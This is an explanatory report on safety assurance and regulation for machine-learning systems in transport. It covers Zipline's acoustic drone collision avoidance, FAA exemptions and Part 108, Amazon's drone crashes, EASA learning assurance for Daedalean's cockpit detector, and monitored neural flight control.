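### The United Nations regulation

Many countries use UN regulations to approve vehicles before sale. One of these regulations has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, but only in cars with a driver who must be ready to take over.

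In January 2026, a UN working party on automated vehicles agreed a draft regulation covering automated driving systems in general and sent it to the UN's vehicle regulation forum for a vote in June. The regulation cannot take effect before early 2027, because the treaty governing such rules requires at least six months between adoption and entry into force.

The draft requires a manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. That standard is higher than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark and closer to the model driver in Waymo's collision avoidance tests. The manufacturer has to submit a safety case and prove that it has a working safety management system. The authority then audits both and checks the vehicle on a test track and on public roads. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it also has to show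 that the simulation is credible.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles in service and report serious incidents and newly discovered risks. The United States does not belong to the treaty under which countries recognise each other's approvals, so the regulation would not by itself change how Waymo or Tesla operates there.

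## Delivery drones: detecting other aircraft under operating limits

Zipline, an American company, delivers medical supplies and retail orders with small drones that use neural networks to listen for other aircraft. A collision with a light aeroplane could kill everyone on board, but few aircraft fly where the drones do, and Zipline's safety argument depends on this. The network does not have to detect every aircraft, because low altitude, routes with little air traffic and radio warnings already keep the risk of collision small.

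Zipline's first drone, called Platform 1 or the Sparrow, weighs less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and carries about 4 pounds, according to FAA (2026), a review of the company's service in Arkansas. A launcher throws it into the air, it drops its package by parachute, and a wire catches it on its return. It flies at about 60 miles an hour, 300 to 400 feet above the ground.

The pilot of a light aeroplane avoids other aircraft by looking out of the window. A drone has nobody on board to look, so American rules have required the remote pilot or a network of observers to keep it in sight throughout the flight (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). Zipline needed a waiver of the rule that requires pilots to see and avoid other aircraft before it could fly further in Salt Lake City (FAA, 2022).

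Many aircraft broadcast their position by a radio system called ADS-B, and a drone can pick up these broadcasts with a small receiver. Zipline's engineers say in sUAS News' *Zipline* that about 30% of small private planes don't broadcast this way. They also say that a radar or lidar with enough range in every direction would weigh more than the drone, and that cameras have difficulty detecting a plane at even half the distance at which microphones can.

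### How the drone locates an aircraft by sound

Eight microphones sit on thin probes along the front edge of the 11-foot wing, according to Popular Science's *These drones can avoid midair collisions by listening for other aircraft*. Sound from the right reaches the right-hand microphones first. For two microphones a distance d apart, the delay is

t = d × sin θ ÷ c

where θ is the angle between straight ahead and the source, and c is the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. If the microphones are 1 metre apart and an aircraft is 30 degrees to the right, the left microphone picks up its sound 0.5 ÷ 340 seconds later, or about 1.5 milliseconds. Software that measures this delay can calculate the angle. But an aircraft behind the drone, 30 degrees to the right of its tail, would cause the same delay, and the delay gives no information about distance.

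Air rushing over the microphones can drown out a distant engine. To reduce this problem, beamforming software picks a direction, shifts the eight recordings in time so that sound from that direction lines up, and adds them together. This strengthens the sound, while wind noise partly cancels out because it differs between microphones. Ideally, eight microphones increase the signal power eightfold relative to the noise. This would nearly triple the detection range, because sound power falls with the square of distance.

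Deep-learning models then decide whether the sound comes from an aircraft. *Acoustic based detection and avoidance for aircraft* (2025), a US patent, covers several possible designs. It matches the description of Zipline's application in New Atlas' *Acoustic awareness system could open the floodgates for drone delivery*. All the designs use the regular rhythm of engines and propellers, which wind lacks. For example, a two-bladed propeller turning 2,400 times a minute produces 80 pulses a second, along with fainter tones at 160 Hz, 240 Hz and so on.

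In one of the patent's designs, software turns the recording into a picture of its frequencies over time, which a convolutional network analyses. Developers train the network on recordings of aircraft at known positions. It outputs the probability that an aircraft is present and a probability for each of 64 directions. Each direction covers 5.6 degrees, or nearly 200 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres. The drone can estimate the aircraft's distance and height by rolling or turning and measuring how the sound changes.

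A tracker combines these outputs over time. It keeps many hypotheses, each assuming a position, direction, speed and type of aircraft. Every fraction of a second, it compares them with the latest sound and gradually discards those that fit badly. After a few seconds, the rest cluster around the aircraft's likely position. A single wrong output from the network has little effect on the cluster, but a series of similar errors can move it to the wrong place.

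Planning software then keeps the drone on course, changes its course or sends it home. The drone may also turn away and circle until the other aircraft has gone. The patent's example is a clear zone with a radius of 2,000 feet (610 metres) around the drone.

This leaves little time in the worst case. New Atlas gives the system's range as up to 2 kilometres. If a light aeroplane flies straight at the drone at 62 metres per second and the drone flies towards it at 27 metres per second, sound emitted 2 kilometres away takes more than five seconds to reach the drone. By then, the two are only about 1.5 kilometres apart. If the drone turned at once to fly at right angles to the aeroplane's path, they would pass about 600 metres apart. If the tracker needed another three seconds to confirm the detection before the drone turned, they would pass about 500 metres apart.

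Microphones are of little use for detecting gliders and hot-air balloons, which make almost no noise. Zipline's chief technology officer, Keenan Wyrobek, points out that faster aircraft, which leave the drone less time to react, tend to be louder, so the system can detect them from further away.

### Zipline's tests

Zipline collected training data from about 15,000 planned encounters between a drone and a crewed aircraft. Its engineers ran millions of simulated encounters, varying the wind, the terrain, the drone's route and the other aircraft's approach. They then checked the system against tens of thousands of encounters in the air with hired pilots. These figures come from the company.

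Before Zipline had approval to let the software steer its drones, it flew some with the microphones on and the software disconnected from the controls. Engineers later compared what the software would have done with what it should have done. In February 2023, the FAA let Zipline turn on the software in the airspace around major airports to collect more data, according to the agency's *BEYOND*.

This is a sensible sequence of tests, but Zipline does not appear to have published how often the system missed an aircraft or raised a false alarm. The simulations are only as accurate as their model of how engine noise travels through wind and over hills. The hired pilots provided real noise, but they flew planned approaches, and a crop-duster that pulls up from behind a row of trees may sound quite different.

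False alarms matter less here than in emergency braking, because a drone that makes an unnecessary turn usually just delivers late. Engineers can therefore make the system react to faint or doubtful sounds, so that it misses fewer aircraft. But they have to limit this sensitivity, because every detour uses battery power and could bring the drone closer to another aircraft.

### What the FAA accepted

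The FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; Zipline, Inc* (2023) announced Zipline's request to replace its visual observers with the detect-and-avoid system. The FAA agreed that September and authorised deliveries without observers around Salt Lake City and in Bentonville, Arkansas (FAA, 2023).

The FAA's letter contained little new reasoning. In a passage quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Authorizes Zipline for BVLOS Flights*, the FAA said that its reasons for granting earlier exemptions to UPS Flight Forward and the drone maker Matternet also applied to Zipline. The FAA calls this a "summary grant".

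FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) sets out UPS's case for a different system, in which a ground radar replaces observers for flights of Matternet drones. The radar shows nearby aircraft to a remote pilot. An aircraft's symbol turns yellow when the aircraft comes close, and red when the aircraft is likely to come within both 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically of the drone. The pilot must then choose a manoeuvre, such as holding position or reversing course. UPS tested the radar's accuracy, then the pilot's display, then the manoeuvres, and argued that the system was at least as safe as having observers.

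Zipline and UPS both replace observers with electronic detection on planned low-altitude routes. But Zipline's drone carries its own sensors, relies on neural networks to interpret their data and can manoeuvre without waiting for a pilot. UPS's radar tests provide no evidence about the sensors, the networks or the automatic manoeuvres. The FDA's comparison of Transpara with a wrist-fracture detector had a similar weakness, but ScreenPoint also supplied a study of Transpara itself. The FAA may have examined Zipline's own test data just as closely, but the summary grant does not make its findings public.

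The Air Line Pilots Association and the National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-dusters, objected that Zipline had not shown its system was as safe as observers. The FAA replied that the system would be safe enough when combined with the conditions the agency imposed, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. The approval therefore covers an operation in specified places, whereas certified equipment in a crewed aircraft has to work wherever the aircraft may fly.

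The FAA attached 95 conditions to the exemption. Zipline had to fly the Sparrow below 400 feet, submit a collision-avoidance plan for every location and keep a list of all the aircraft's components. The remote pilot remained responsible for keeping the drone well clear of crewed aircraft and other drones. The exemption was due to expire after two years, in September 2025, which gave the FAA a deadline for reviewing the evidence again.

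Zipline's newer Platform 2 drone hovers and lowers packages on a tether. For test flights, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2024) let one pilot control up to 35 of these drones but required enough observers to watch the airspace for two miles around each. Zipline also had to confirm that the detect-and-avoid system was working and stop flying if an outside aircraft entered the area. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), for later tests, still required observers. Neither waiver allowed paid deliveries.

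Paid deliveries need a separate approval. AVweb's *FAA Authorizes First Commercial Use Of BVLOS Drone Operations* reports that in July 2024 the FAA authorised Zipline and its competitor Wing to deliver around Dallas without observers. 50SKYSHADES's *FAA Approves First Commercial Drone Flights Beyond Visual Line of Sight* adds that the flights stay below 400 feet and away from crewed aircraft. The two companies share their planned routes so that their drones avoid each other, but this does not help with a private plane that takes no part in the scheme. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2025) covers Platform 2 deliveries in the same region, which Zipline flies under an exemption and an air carrier certificate.

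### The risk ratio and the limits-on-exposure argument

ASTM F3442, an industry standard for detect-and-avoid systems on smaller drones, measures their benefit with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of a near collision with the system ÷ risk without it

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.1 means it removes 90% of the risk. The ratio also includes near collisions that the system causes, for example by turning the drone into the path of an aircraft that would have missed it.

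Engineers can estimate the ratio by simulating the same encounters with the system on and off. In the invented example below, drones without a detect-and-avoid system have 100 near collisions, 70 of them with aircraft that broadcast their position. With the system, the microphones and neural network fail to prevent 8 of the 30 near collisions with aircraft that don't broadcast, and needless manoeuvres cause one more near collision.

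| Other aircraft | Near collisions without the system | Near collisions with it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position | 70 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| Silent | 30 | 9 | 0.30 |
| All | 100 | 12.5 | 0.125 |

Aircraft that do not broadcast account for 30% of the original risk but 72% of the remaining risk. The drone has two ways to detect aircraft that broadcast but only its microphones to detect those that do not, so the network matters most for detecting aircraft that do not broadcast.

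The risk ratio does not show how often near collisions will happen, because that also depends on how many aircraft are nearby:

near collisions per flight hour = rate without the system × risk ratio

If a drone without the system would have one near collision in 100,000 hours on a certain route, the system in the example reduces that to one in 800,000 hours. Moving the route away from a small airfield might cut encounters by three quarters, which would reduce the rate to one in 3.2 million hours. To reach the same rate by improving detection alone, engineers would have to lower the risk ratio from 0.125 to about 0.03.

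Under the limits-on-exposure argument, a network that fails in more than a quarter of dangerous encounters with silent aircraft can still be part of an acceptable operation if those encounters are rare enough. The 400-foot limit makes them rarer because most crewed aircraft fly higher except near airports. Helicopters and crop-dusters do not, which explains why the crop-dusting industry in particular wanted more data.

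By September 2023, Zipline had flown more than 50 million miles without a major safety incident, or roughly 800,000 hours at 60 miles an hour. Much of this was in African countries, and the detection software was not in control on many of the flights. The record mainly supports the claim about exposure, since it suggests that drones on these routes seldom meet other aircraft. It provides little evidence of what the network does when they meet one.

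The argument also weakens as the fleet grows. Zipline wants to expand from hundreds of drones to hundreds of thousands. In the example, 300 drones that each fly 2,000 hours a year would have a near collision about every 16 months. A fleet a thousand times larger would have about 750 a year at the same hourly rate, and it would probably also have to use busier airspace. The larger fleet may therefore need a lower risk ratio than is acceptable today.

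To notice such a change, regulators would need reports from the drones in service. Zipline has asked the FAA to exempt it from filing reports on service difficulties and mechanical interruptions, according to NAAA (2026). These reports cover equipment faults, so they could include a broken microphone but would not include aircraft that the network failed to detect.

### Amazon's collisions with a crane

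Amazon's MK30 delivery drone also uses machine learning to detect obstacles. It weighs more than 80 pounds, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same stationary crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about two miles from their launch site.

The crew had raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) puts the first collision at about 9:49. The crane operator stopped work and was assessing the damage when the second drone hit, at about 9:58 according to the NTSB report on that aircraft. A battery caught fire. One person received treatment for smoke inhalation, but nobody was seriously hurt, according to Particle News' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone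 Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*.

The board gave no cause in its preliminary findings. Particle News reports that Amazon's internal review found no fault in the system. If that is right, the case resembles the hazards that ISO 21448 covers in cars, where every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. The drones' sensors did not prevent two collisions with a large, stationary crane in daylight. The public evidence does not show whether the software failed to recognise the crane, recognised it too late or was not meant to look for such obstacles while cruising.

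Nobody stopped the second drone in the nine minutes after the first collision, so the second collision was avoidable even if the first was not. As with Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes, identical software repeated the error in the same situation. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reports that Amazon resumed deliveries two days after the crash. Amazon added visual inspections for moving obstructions, which reduce the drones' exposure to them but don't change the drones' perception.

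Two MK30s had also crashed in December 2024 at Amazon's test site in Pendleton, Oregon. According to press reports based on the safety board's records, false lidar readings in rain caused the software to register the drones as landed and cut power to the propellers in mid-air. The failure was in sensing height above the ground rather than in recognizing obstacles. Amazon paused deliveries and resumed them in March 2025, according to Awesome Capital's *FAA, NTSB probing Amazon over drone collision* (2025).

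Zipline's microphones would not have detected the crane either, because they are used to detect aircraft by sound. A safety case that relies on there being few aircraft nearby has to address fixed obstacles separately, and a new crane on the route makes an earlier survey out of date.

### The proposed Part 108

The FAA wants to replace individual exemptions for flights beyond the operator's sight with a general rule, Part 108. DLA Piper (2025) describes the August 2025 proposal as performance-based and open to uses from package delivery to farming, though not to carrying people. Drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from sites with controlled access and boundaries approved by the FAA, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The proposal also sets standards for the aircraft and for keeping them separated.

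The most disputed part of the proposal is its right-of-way rule. At present, drones must avoid crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, drones would generally have right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position by ADS-B (PolicyRisk, *FAA Reopens Debate on Drones Flying Beyond Pilot's Line of Sight*, 2026).

This rule would reduce what a safety case has to show about the neural network. A drone needs a radio receiver and conventional software to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position. It needs microphones and a neural network only for aircraft that don't broadcast. Where drones had right of way over those aircraft, the aircraft's pilots would be responsible for avoiding a collision, and they would have to spot a small drone against the ground in time to turn. The rule would not make a collision less likely unless more private pilots fitted ADS-B transmitters.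 An operator who kept a system like Zipline's would still reduce the risk.

A presidential order set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule. The FAA missed it and reopened the proposal for comments twice, according to DroneXL (2026). *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July 2026, one of the last steps before publication. The text was not yet public, so the FAA may have changed the right-of-way provision.

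## Civil aircraft cockpits: assurance of the learning process

As of October 2026, neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) appears to have certified a neural network for a safety function in a crewed civil aircraft. The leading candidate is a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that alerts pilots to other aircraft. Its safety argument relies on learning assurance, which is evidence that the developers controlled the data, training and testing.

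The expected approval date has slipped repeatedly. Avidyne, an American avionics maker, developed the aeroplane version, PilotEye, with Daedalean. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 and expected approval in 2023 (the trade publication AIN, 2022). By 2025, approval of both PilotEye and the helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, was expected at the end of that year (AIN, 2025). In October 2025, *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, reported that regulators had still not certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

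By then the product had passed two of the four audits that regulators hold during a software project. These audits normally cover planning, development, verification and final approval, in that order. The third, due to start in summer 2025, would therefore cover verification, where a network differs most from ordinary software.

In January 2026 the European arms maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus's announcement (2026) describes Daedalean's technology as "certified" but does not name a certificate, an aircraft or a regulator, so it is poor evidence of an approval. Destinus said that civil work would continue, but it put Daedalean's former chief executive in charge of military programmes. By April, Destinus (2026) was describing itself as focused on "scalable strike and interception systems". The civil project may be continuing, but it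 now competes with military work for the same engineers.

Another candidate for first approval is a system that warns pilots when they are likely to run off the end of the runway. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA to approve AI in such a system within 12 months, followed by traffic detection. EASA approved an overrun warning system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026. But AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms", and Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) calls the system "energy-based". Neither description implies a neural network, because conventional software can calculate a stopping distance from the aircraft's speed, height and position.

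### What Daedalean's detector does

PilotEye uses three cameras, one facing forward and one on each side. A neural network searches the images for aircraft, and the system shows the pilot where they are. The system also uses radio signals from aircraft that broadcast their position. The cameras matter most for detecting aircraft that do not broadcast, such as many gliders. Microphones play the same role on Zipline's drones.

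The network has to recognise aircraft from very few pixels. A light aeroplane with an 11-metre wingspan covers about 0.2 degrees of the view at a distance of 3 kilometres. A camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view would show it about 14 pixels wide. Two such aeroplanes, 3 kilometres apart and flying towards each other at 60 metres per second each, would meet in 25 seconds. Dirt, fog and rain reduce the network's performance, and Daedalean is working on infrared cameras to help in poor light.

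Daedalean freezes the network before installing it in an aircraft, so the same input always gives the same output, although a slight change in the image can still alter the output. The company tests any update before maintenance staff install it.

### Why Daedalean chose DAL C and a pilot aid

Daedalean is seeking approval at DAL C, the level for systems whose failure would be classed as major. The pilot must still look out for other aircraft, so if the network misses a glider, a pilot who has kept looking is in the same position as without the product.

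DAL C also omits some of the requirements that are least suited to neural networks, such as the stricter structural coverage required at levels A and B. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers have shown some machine-learning systems to be compatible with conventional development assurance up to DAL C, but consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level.

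Daedalean presents the pilot aid as a first step towards a fully autonomous flight control system at up to DAL A. Approval of the aid would give the company experience and flight data, but the company could not reuse the aid's safety argument for an autonomous aircraft, because there would be no pilot to notice a glider that the system missed.

The argument is also weaker if pilots, like drivers of cars with lane-keeping systems, come to rely on the system and pay less attention. Haze or a bright cloud behind the other aircraft can also make it hard for both the camera and the pilot to see that aircraft, so the pilot's check is least useful when the network is most likely to fail.

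### The W-shaped process

EASA and Daedalean developed learning assurance in two joint reports, published in 2020 and 2021 and both titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. EASA expected the first report's "W-shaped assurance cycle" to be a key to approving machine learning in safety-critical uses. AIN (2021) reports that findings from both reports contributed to EASA's proposed guidance for Level 1 applications, in which AI assists a person. Level 2 covers collaboration between people and machines, and Level 3 covers more autonomous machines.

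Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts of the product. The W adds a second V for learning:

1. The team writes requirements for the network and defines its operational design domain, for example daylight flight below a certain altitude in stated visibility.
2. It collects and labels data, then divides them into separate sets for training, for choosing between designs and for the final test.
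3. It chooses the type of network and the training method, and sets the pass marks.
4. It trains the network.
5. It checks the trained network on data that played no part in training, including difficult conditions and small changes to the input.
6. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which may use less precise arithmetic than the computer used for training.
7. It repeats the tests on the converted network and looks for differences.
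8. People who did not do the work check the data and the learning process.
9. The team tests the whole product against the original requirements.

Conventional verification can cover most of steps 6 and 7, because the program that runs the network is ordinary code. The new evidence comes mainly from steps 2 to 5. A team that finds a missing condition in step 5 has to return to step 2, collect more data and train again. Christensen and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, believe the process needs more of this repetition than EASA's W allows, and use an extended version of the W.

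### What the data must contain

The data replace much of the written requirements, so developers must show that the data cover the operational design domain in roughly the right proportions, that the labels are correct, and that nobody has used test data for training.

Coverage is difficult because conditions combine. Suppose a team distinguishes four kinds of terrain, four kinds of sky, four positions of the sun, six types of aircraft and five distances. That gives 1,920 combinations, and testing each with 100 encounters would require 192,000 in total. The team can merge combinations if the differences between them don't matter, but it needs evidence that they don't. It may also have left out a property that matters, such as the colour of the other aircraft.

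Daedalean has divided the world into regions and collects data by flying its own aircraft and helicopter over terrain ranging from deserts to mountains in Europe and the United States. According to its chief executive in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), the company verifies the network on a separate set of data before locking it. The test images have to come from different flights than the training images. If one image of a glider goes into the training set and the next, taken a tenth of a second later, goes into the test set, the network will do well on the test without having learned to recognise other gliders.

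In a joint research project with the FAA, a Daedalean network that guides landings detected a runway from almost 5 kilometres away, even though that runway was not in its training data, according to AVweb. The result is encouraging, but one runway gives little idea of how often the network would fail on others.

### From test results to real performance

A network usually makes more errors in service than in its tests suggest, partly because a test covers only a sample of what it will meet. A generalisation bound puts a limit on that difference. If n test cases are independent and come from the same conditions as later flights, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most

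exp(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to a small risk δ of being wrong and solving for ε gives

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

With δ at 1%, the margin is 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 cases and about 0.15 points for a million. Sharper formulas exist for rare errors, but they all require independent cases, and images from the same encounter are not independent. If 100,000 test images show only 500 encounters, counting images gives a margin of 0.5 points, while counting encounters gives 6.8 points, a much more realistic allowance for meeting a new aircraft.

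Developers can also try to predict the gap from the training data and the design of the network, without a separate test. These bounds depend on the network's capacity, which is roughly how many different patterns it could memorise:

gap ≤ about √((capacity + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n)

A network's capacity is usually at least comparable to its number of weights. With several million weights and one million training images, the formula allows a gap of more than 100%, which is too loose to be useful. Such networks often perform well on new images anyway, but the formula can't explain or guarantee this.

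EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* asks for a quantified bound. According to Christensen and colleagues, it also acknowledges that bounds from learning theory are typically too loose for large networks. EASA funded MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning, which looked for better guarantees on generalisation and on the completeness of data. For now, developers of large networks must rely mainly on separate test data, and the results hold only if later flights resemble the test data.

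### From wrong images to failures per flight hour

Aviation regulators limit failures per flight hour, but tests of a neural network measure errors per image. Converting one rate to the other requires accounting for the tracking software, which combines the network's results from successive images and ignores brief errors.

Suppose a camera takes 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the network reports a non-existent aircraft in one image out of 1,000. That makes 36 false detections an hour. To reduce false warnings, the tracking software warns the pilot only after five detections in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of five in a row would be one in 1,000⁵, and the pilot would get a false warning about once in 28 billion hours.

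Now suppose the errors come from objects that the network mistakes for a helicopter, such as a traffic cone beside the runway. The cone looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, so the network makes the same mistake again. If each such object stays in view for three seconds, it causes 30 wrong images in a row. The 36 wrong images an hour then give the pilot about 1.2 false warnings an hour, although the error rate per image is unchanged. Waiting for more than 30 images before warning the pilot would remove these false warnings but delay real ones by over three seconds.

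The same problem affects missed aircraft. A white glider in front of a bright cloud can remain hard to detect for the whole encounter. Developers therefore need to count encounters:

missed aircraft per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × share of encounters the system misses

If a pilot has one dangerous encounter in 50 hours and the system misses 2% of them, it misses one every 2,500 hours. For an airliner, the FAA allows a major failure about once in 100,000 hours, though its limits for small aircraft are looser. That miss rate would be far too high if each miss counted as a major failure, but it could be acceptable if the regulator treated misses as a known limit of a pilot aid, like the limited range of a radar. The pilot-aid role therefore affects the required accuracy as well as the development process.

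### Safety Nets: a network with a table of corrections

Some aviation networks do not need an argument about unseen cases, because developers can check every input they have defined. Christensen and colleagues used this property to build what they call Safety Nets for collision avoidance. They started from a decision table that gives the right advice for each combination of conditions, as did the developers of the ACAS Xu networks used in formal proofs.

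They trained small networks to reproduce the table and used the whole table for both training and testing. The networks only need to memorise a finite list, so this is not the serious mistake it would be for a camera network. They then ran the networks on every entry and put the entries the networks got wrong into a correction table. In use, the software checks the correction table first and runs the network only if it finds no match.

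The researchers tested the idea on HCAS, which advises turning, and VCAS, which advises climbing or descending. Both are simplified open-source versions of early ACAS X prototypes. The table below adds the number of corrections and the size of a plain table, both calculated from the published results.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the full decision table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
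| Entries the networks reproduce correctly | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries in the correction table | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per entry | About 2 MiB | About 35 MiB |

(One MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.)

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, and report a large saving. But that table covers a far more detailed system and stores a score for every possible piece of advice, while their Safety Nets return only the best advice. A plain table of the best advice would take less memory than either Safety Net. The researchers estimate that tighter storage could shrink the VCAS version to about 20 MiB, but a plain table packed at two entries per byte would need only about 17 MiB.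 The experiment shows that the correction method works, but does not yet show that it saves memory.

It may do so at full scale. A realistic ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion table entries for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 for each part of HCAS. Nobody has shown how many corrections a network would need for a table of that size.

### What "100% correct" covers

The combined system gives the same advice as the decision table for every entry, so Christensen and colleagues call it 100% correct. The claim applies only to the grid of conditions in the table. Real flight conditions nearly always fall between grid points, and the software then rounds to the nearest one.

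The HCAS grid has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 10,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of almost 800 feet. The grid's values for the time until the two aircraft are closest include a jump from 40 to 60 seconds, where rounding can change the time by up to 10 seconds. Near a boundary between "turn left" and "turn right", such shifts can change the advice.

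The original table-based systems estimate scores between grid points from the surrounding entries, which smooths the change from one point to the next. A 2021 design by Damour and colleagues instead divided the conditions into 304,000 boxes and used formal proof to check the network throughout each box, not just at its corners. Boxes that failed the check went into the correction table. But the study covered only one value of the time to closest approach, and it kept both aircraft at fixed speeds.

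Agreement with the table also does not show that the table is right. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and the guarantee does not cover wrong sensor readings or a pilot who reacts late. A developer would need separate evidence for each of these, as with a conventional collision-avoidance system.

Within those limits, the Safety Net keeps the advice at the grid points correct even if the network is badly trained, though the correction table gets larger. The safety argument therefore depends on a complete check of the finished product, and hardly at all on the training. Learning assurance for a camera cannot provide this, because no such table exists for images. Even a picture of 20 by 20 pixels, each either on or off, has 2^400 possible versions, and nobody has a list of the right answer for each.

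### The rules in October 2026

EASA has moved from research to draft rules on machine learning but has not finished them. It published *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* in December 2021, and a second issue in 2024 added Level 2. EASA has also issued a special condition for individual projects that prescribes the Level 1 guidance, so an applicant does not have to wait for a general rule.

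In November 2025, EASA proposed its first general rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal is planned, with requirements for particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA published a proposed third issue of its guidance, which extends the scope from machine learning to AI in general. EASA (2026) describes its approach as human-centred and based on risk over a product's whole life. Until the rules are final, applicants risk preparing evidence for objectives that later change.

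A joint industry working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing a more detailed standard, ED-324/ARP6983. It would give developers of machine-learning systems a list of objectives to meet, as DO-178 does for conventional software. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *AI/ML and Autonomy in Avionics* gave mid-2026 as the target for publication, but in October 2026 the standard was still a draft, due by the end of the year.

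The FAA works case by case. In 2022, it wrote an issue paper for Daedalean's product. An issue paper records how an applicant will deal with questions the existing rules don't answer. EASA issued its own equivalent, according to Daedalean. Working case by case lets the FAA learn from a real product before it writes a general policy. But other companies cannot easily see what the FAA accepted, and an agreement on one traffic detector does not settle what a landing system would need.

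The FAA and EASA are reviewing Daedalean's application at the same time and following each other's progress. In 2026 they also agreed to work on harmonising approvals of advanced technology, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026). If their requirements still differed, a manufacturer might have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network.

### Whether good process can replace verified behaviour

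The best argument for learning assurance is that regulators already accept process evidence under DO-178 in place of a measured failure rate, and this has worked well. Learning assurance requires comparable discipline and should catch many mistakes, such as wrong labels, missing weather conditions or test images that leaked into training. It also leaves a record that an assessor can inspect, which a good test score alone does not.

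The comparison with DO-178 is imperfect, however, because part of DO-178's process examines the finished code, while learning assurance mostly examines how the team chose the images and trained the weights. DO-178 also has decades of service as evidence that its process leads to reliable software. Learning assurance has no such record yet, and can get one only if regulators first approve some products without one.

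Daedalean also helped write the method EASA will use to judge Daedalean's own product. Regulators had few other sources of expertise, and outsiders can criticise the method because the reports are published. But a company is likely to favour requirements it knows it can meet, so review by people with no product to certify would strengthen the case.

Repeating a careful training process does not guarantee the same network. Christensen and colleagues trained each of their designs five times with the same data and settings. The share of table entries that the network got wrong differed between runs, and varied much more for wider networks. Because they had the full table, they could keep the best run and correct its remaining errors. Training a camera network twice may produce two networks that have equal test scores but miss different aircraft, and the process record would be the same for both.

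This matters less for a pilot aid at DAL C, because test flights can measure a useful part of its performance and the pilot may also see the other aircraft. At DAL A, the process evidence would have to support a claim about failures too rare for test flights to reveal, and neither EASA nor the FAA has yet accepted such evidence for that purpose.

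## Experimental fighter aircraft: networks limited by a run-time monitor

NASA, the US Air Force and the Swedish company Saab have used neural networks to help fly fighter aircraft in test flights, with a pilot aboard who could take back control. In the American tests, conventional software also monitored the aircraft and disconnected the network when a limit was reached. Engineers therefore had to trust the monitoring software but did not have to show that the network would always fly safely.

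The US Air Force is closest to fielding such technology with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. It ordered two models into production in June 2026 but does not plan to choose the main supplier of their autonomy software until summer 2027, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* reports that one manufacturer, Anduril, will first deliver aircraft for testing and validation. The CCA was therefore not in service in autumn 2026. The Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). It is unclear from the contract announcements how much of the flying will be learned and how much will follow rules written by programmers.

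### NASA's F-15 networks

Flight-control software is normally designed for a fully working aircraft. If a tail surface jams, the aircraft responds differently to every command, so the software's calculations are wrong. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested whether neural networks could help a pilot keep control after such a failure. It used a heavily modified F-15 with canards (small wings near the front) and no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces.

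Engineers trained the first network on wind-tunnel data, and it did not learn in flight. It estimated how strongly the aircraft would respond to its controls at a given speed and height, and a conventional control algorithm used those estimates. NASA flew this network 15 times in 1999, and NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) reports that the network supplied correct stability data.

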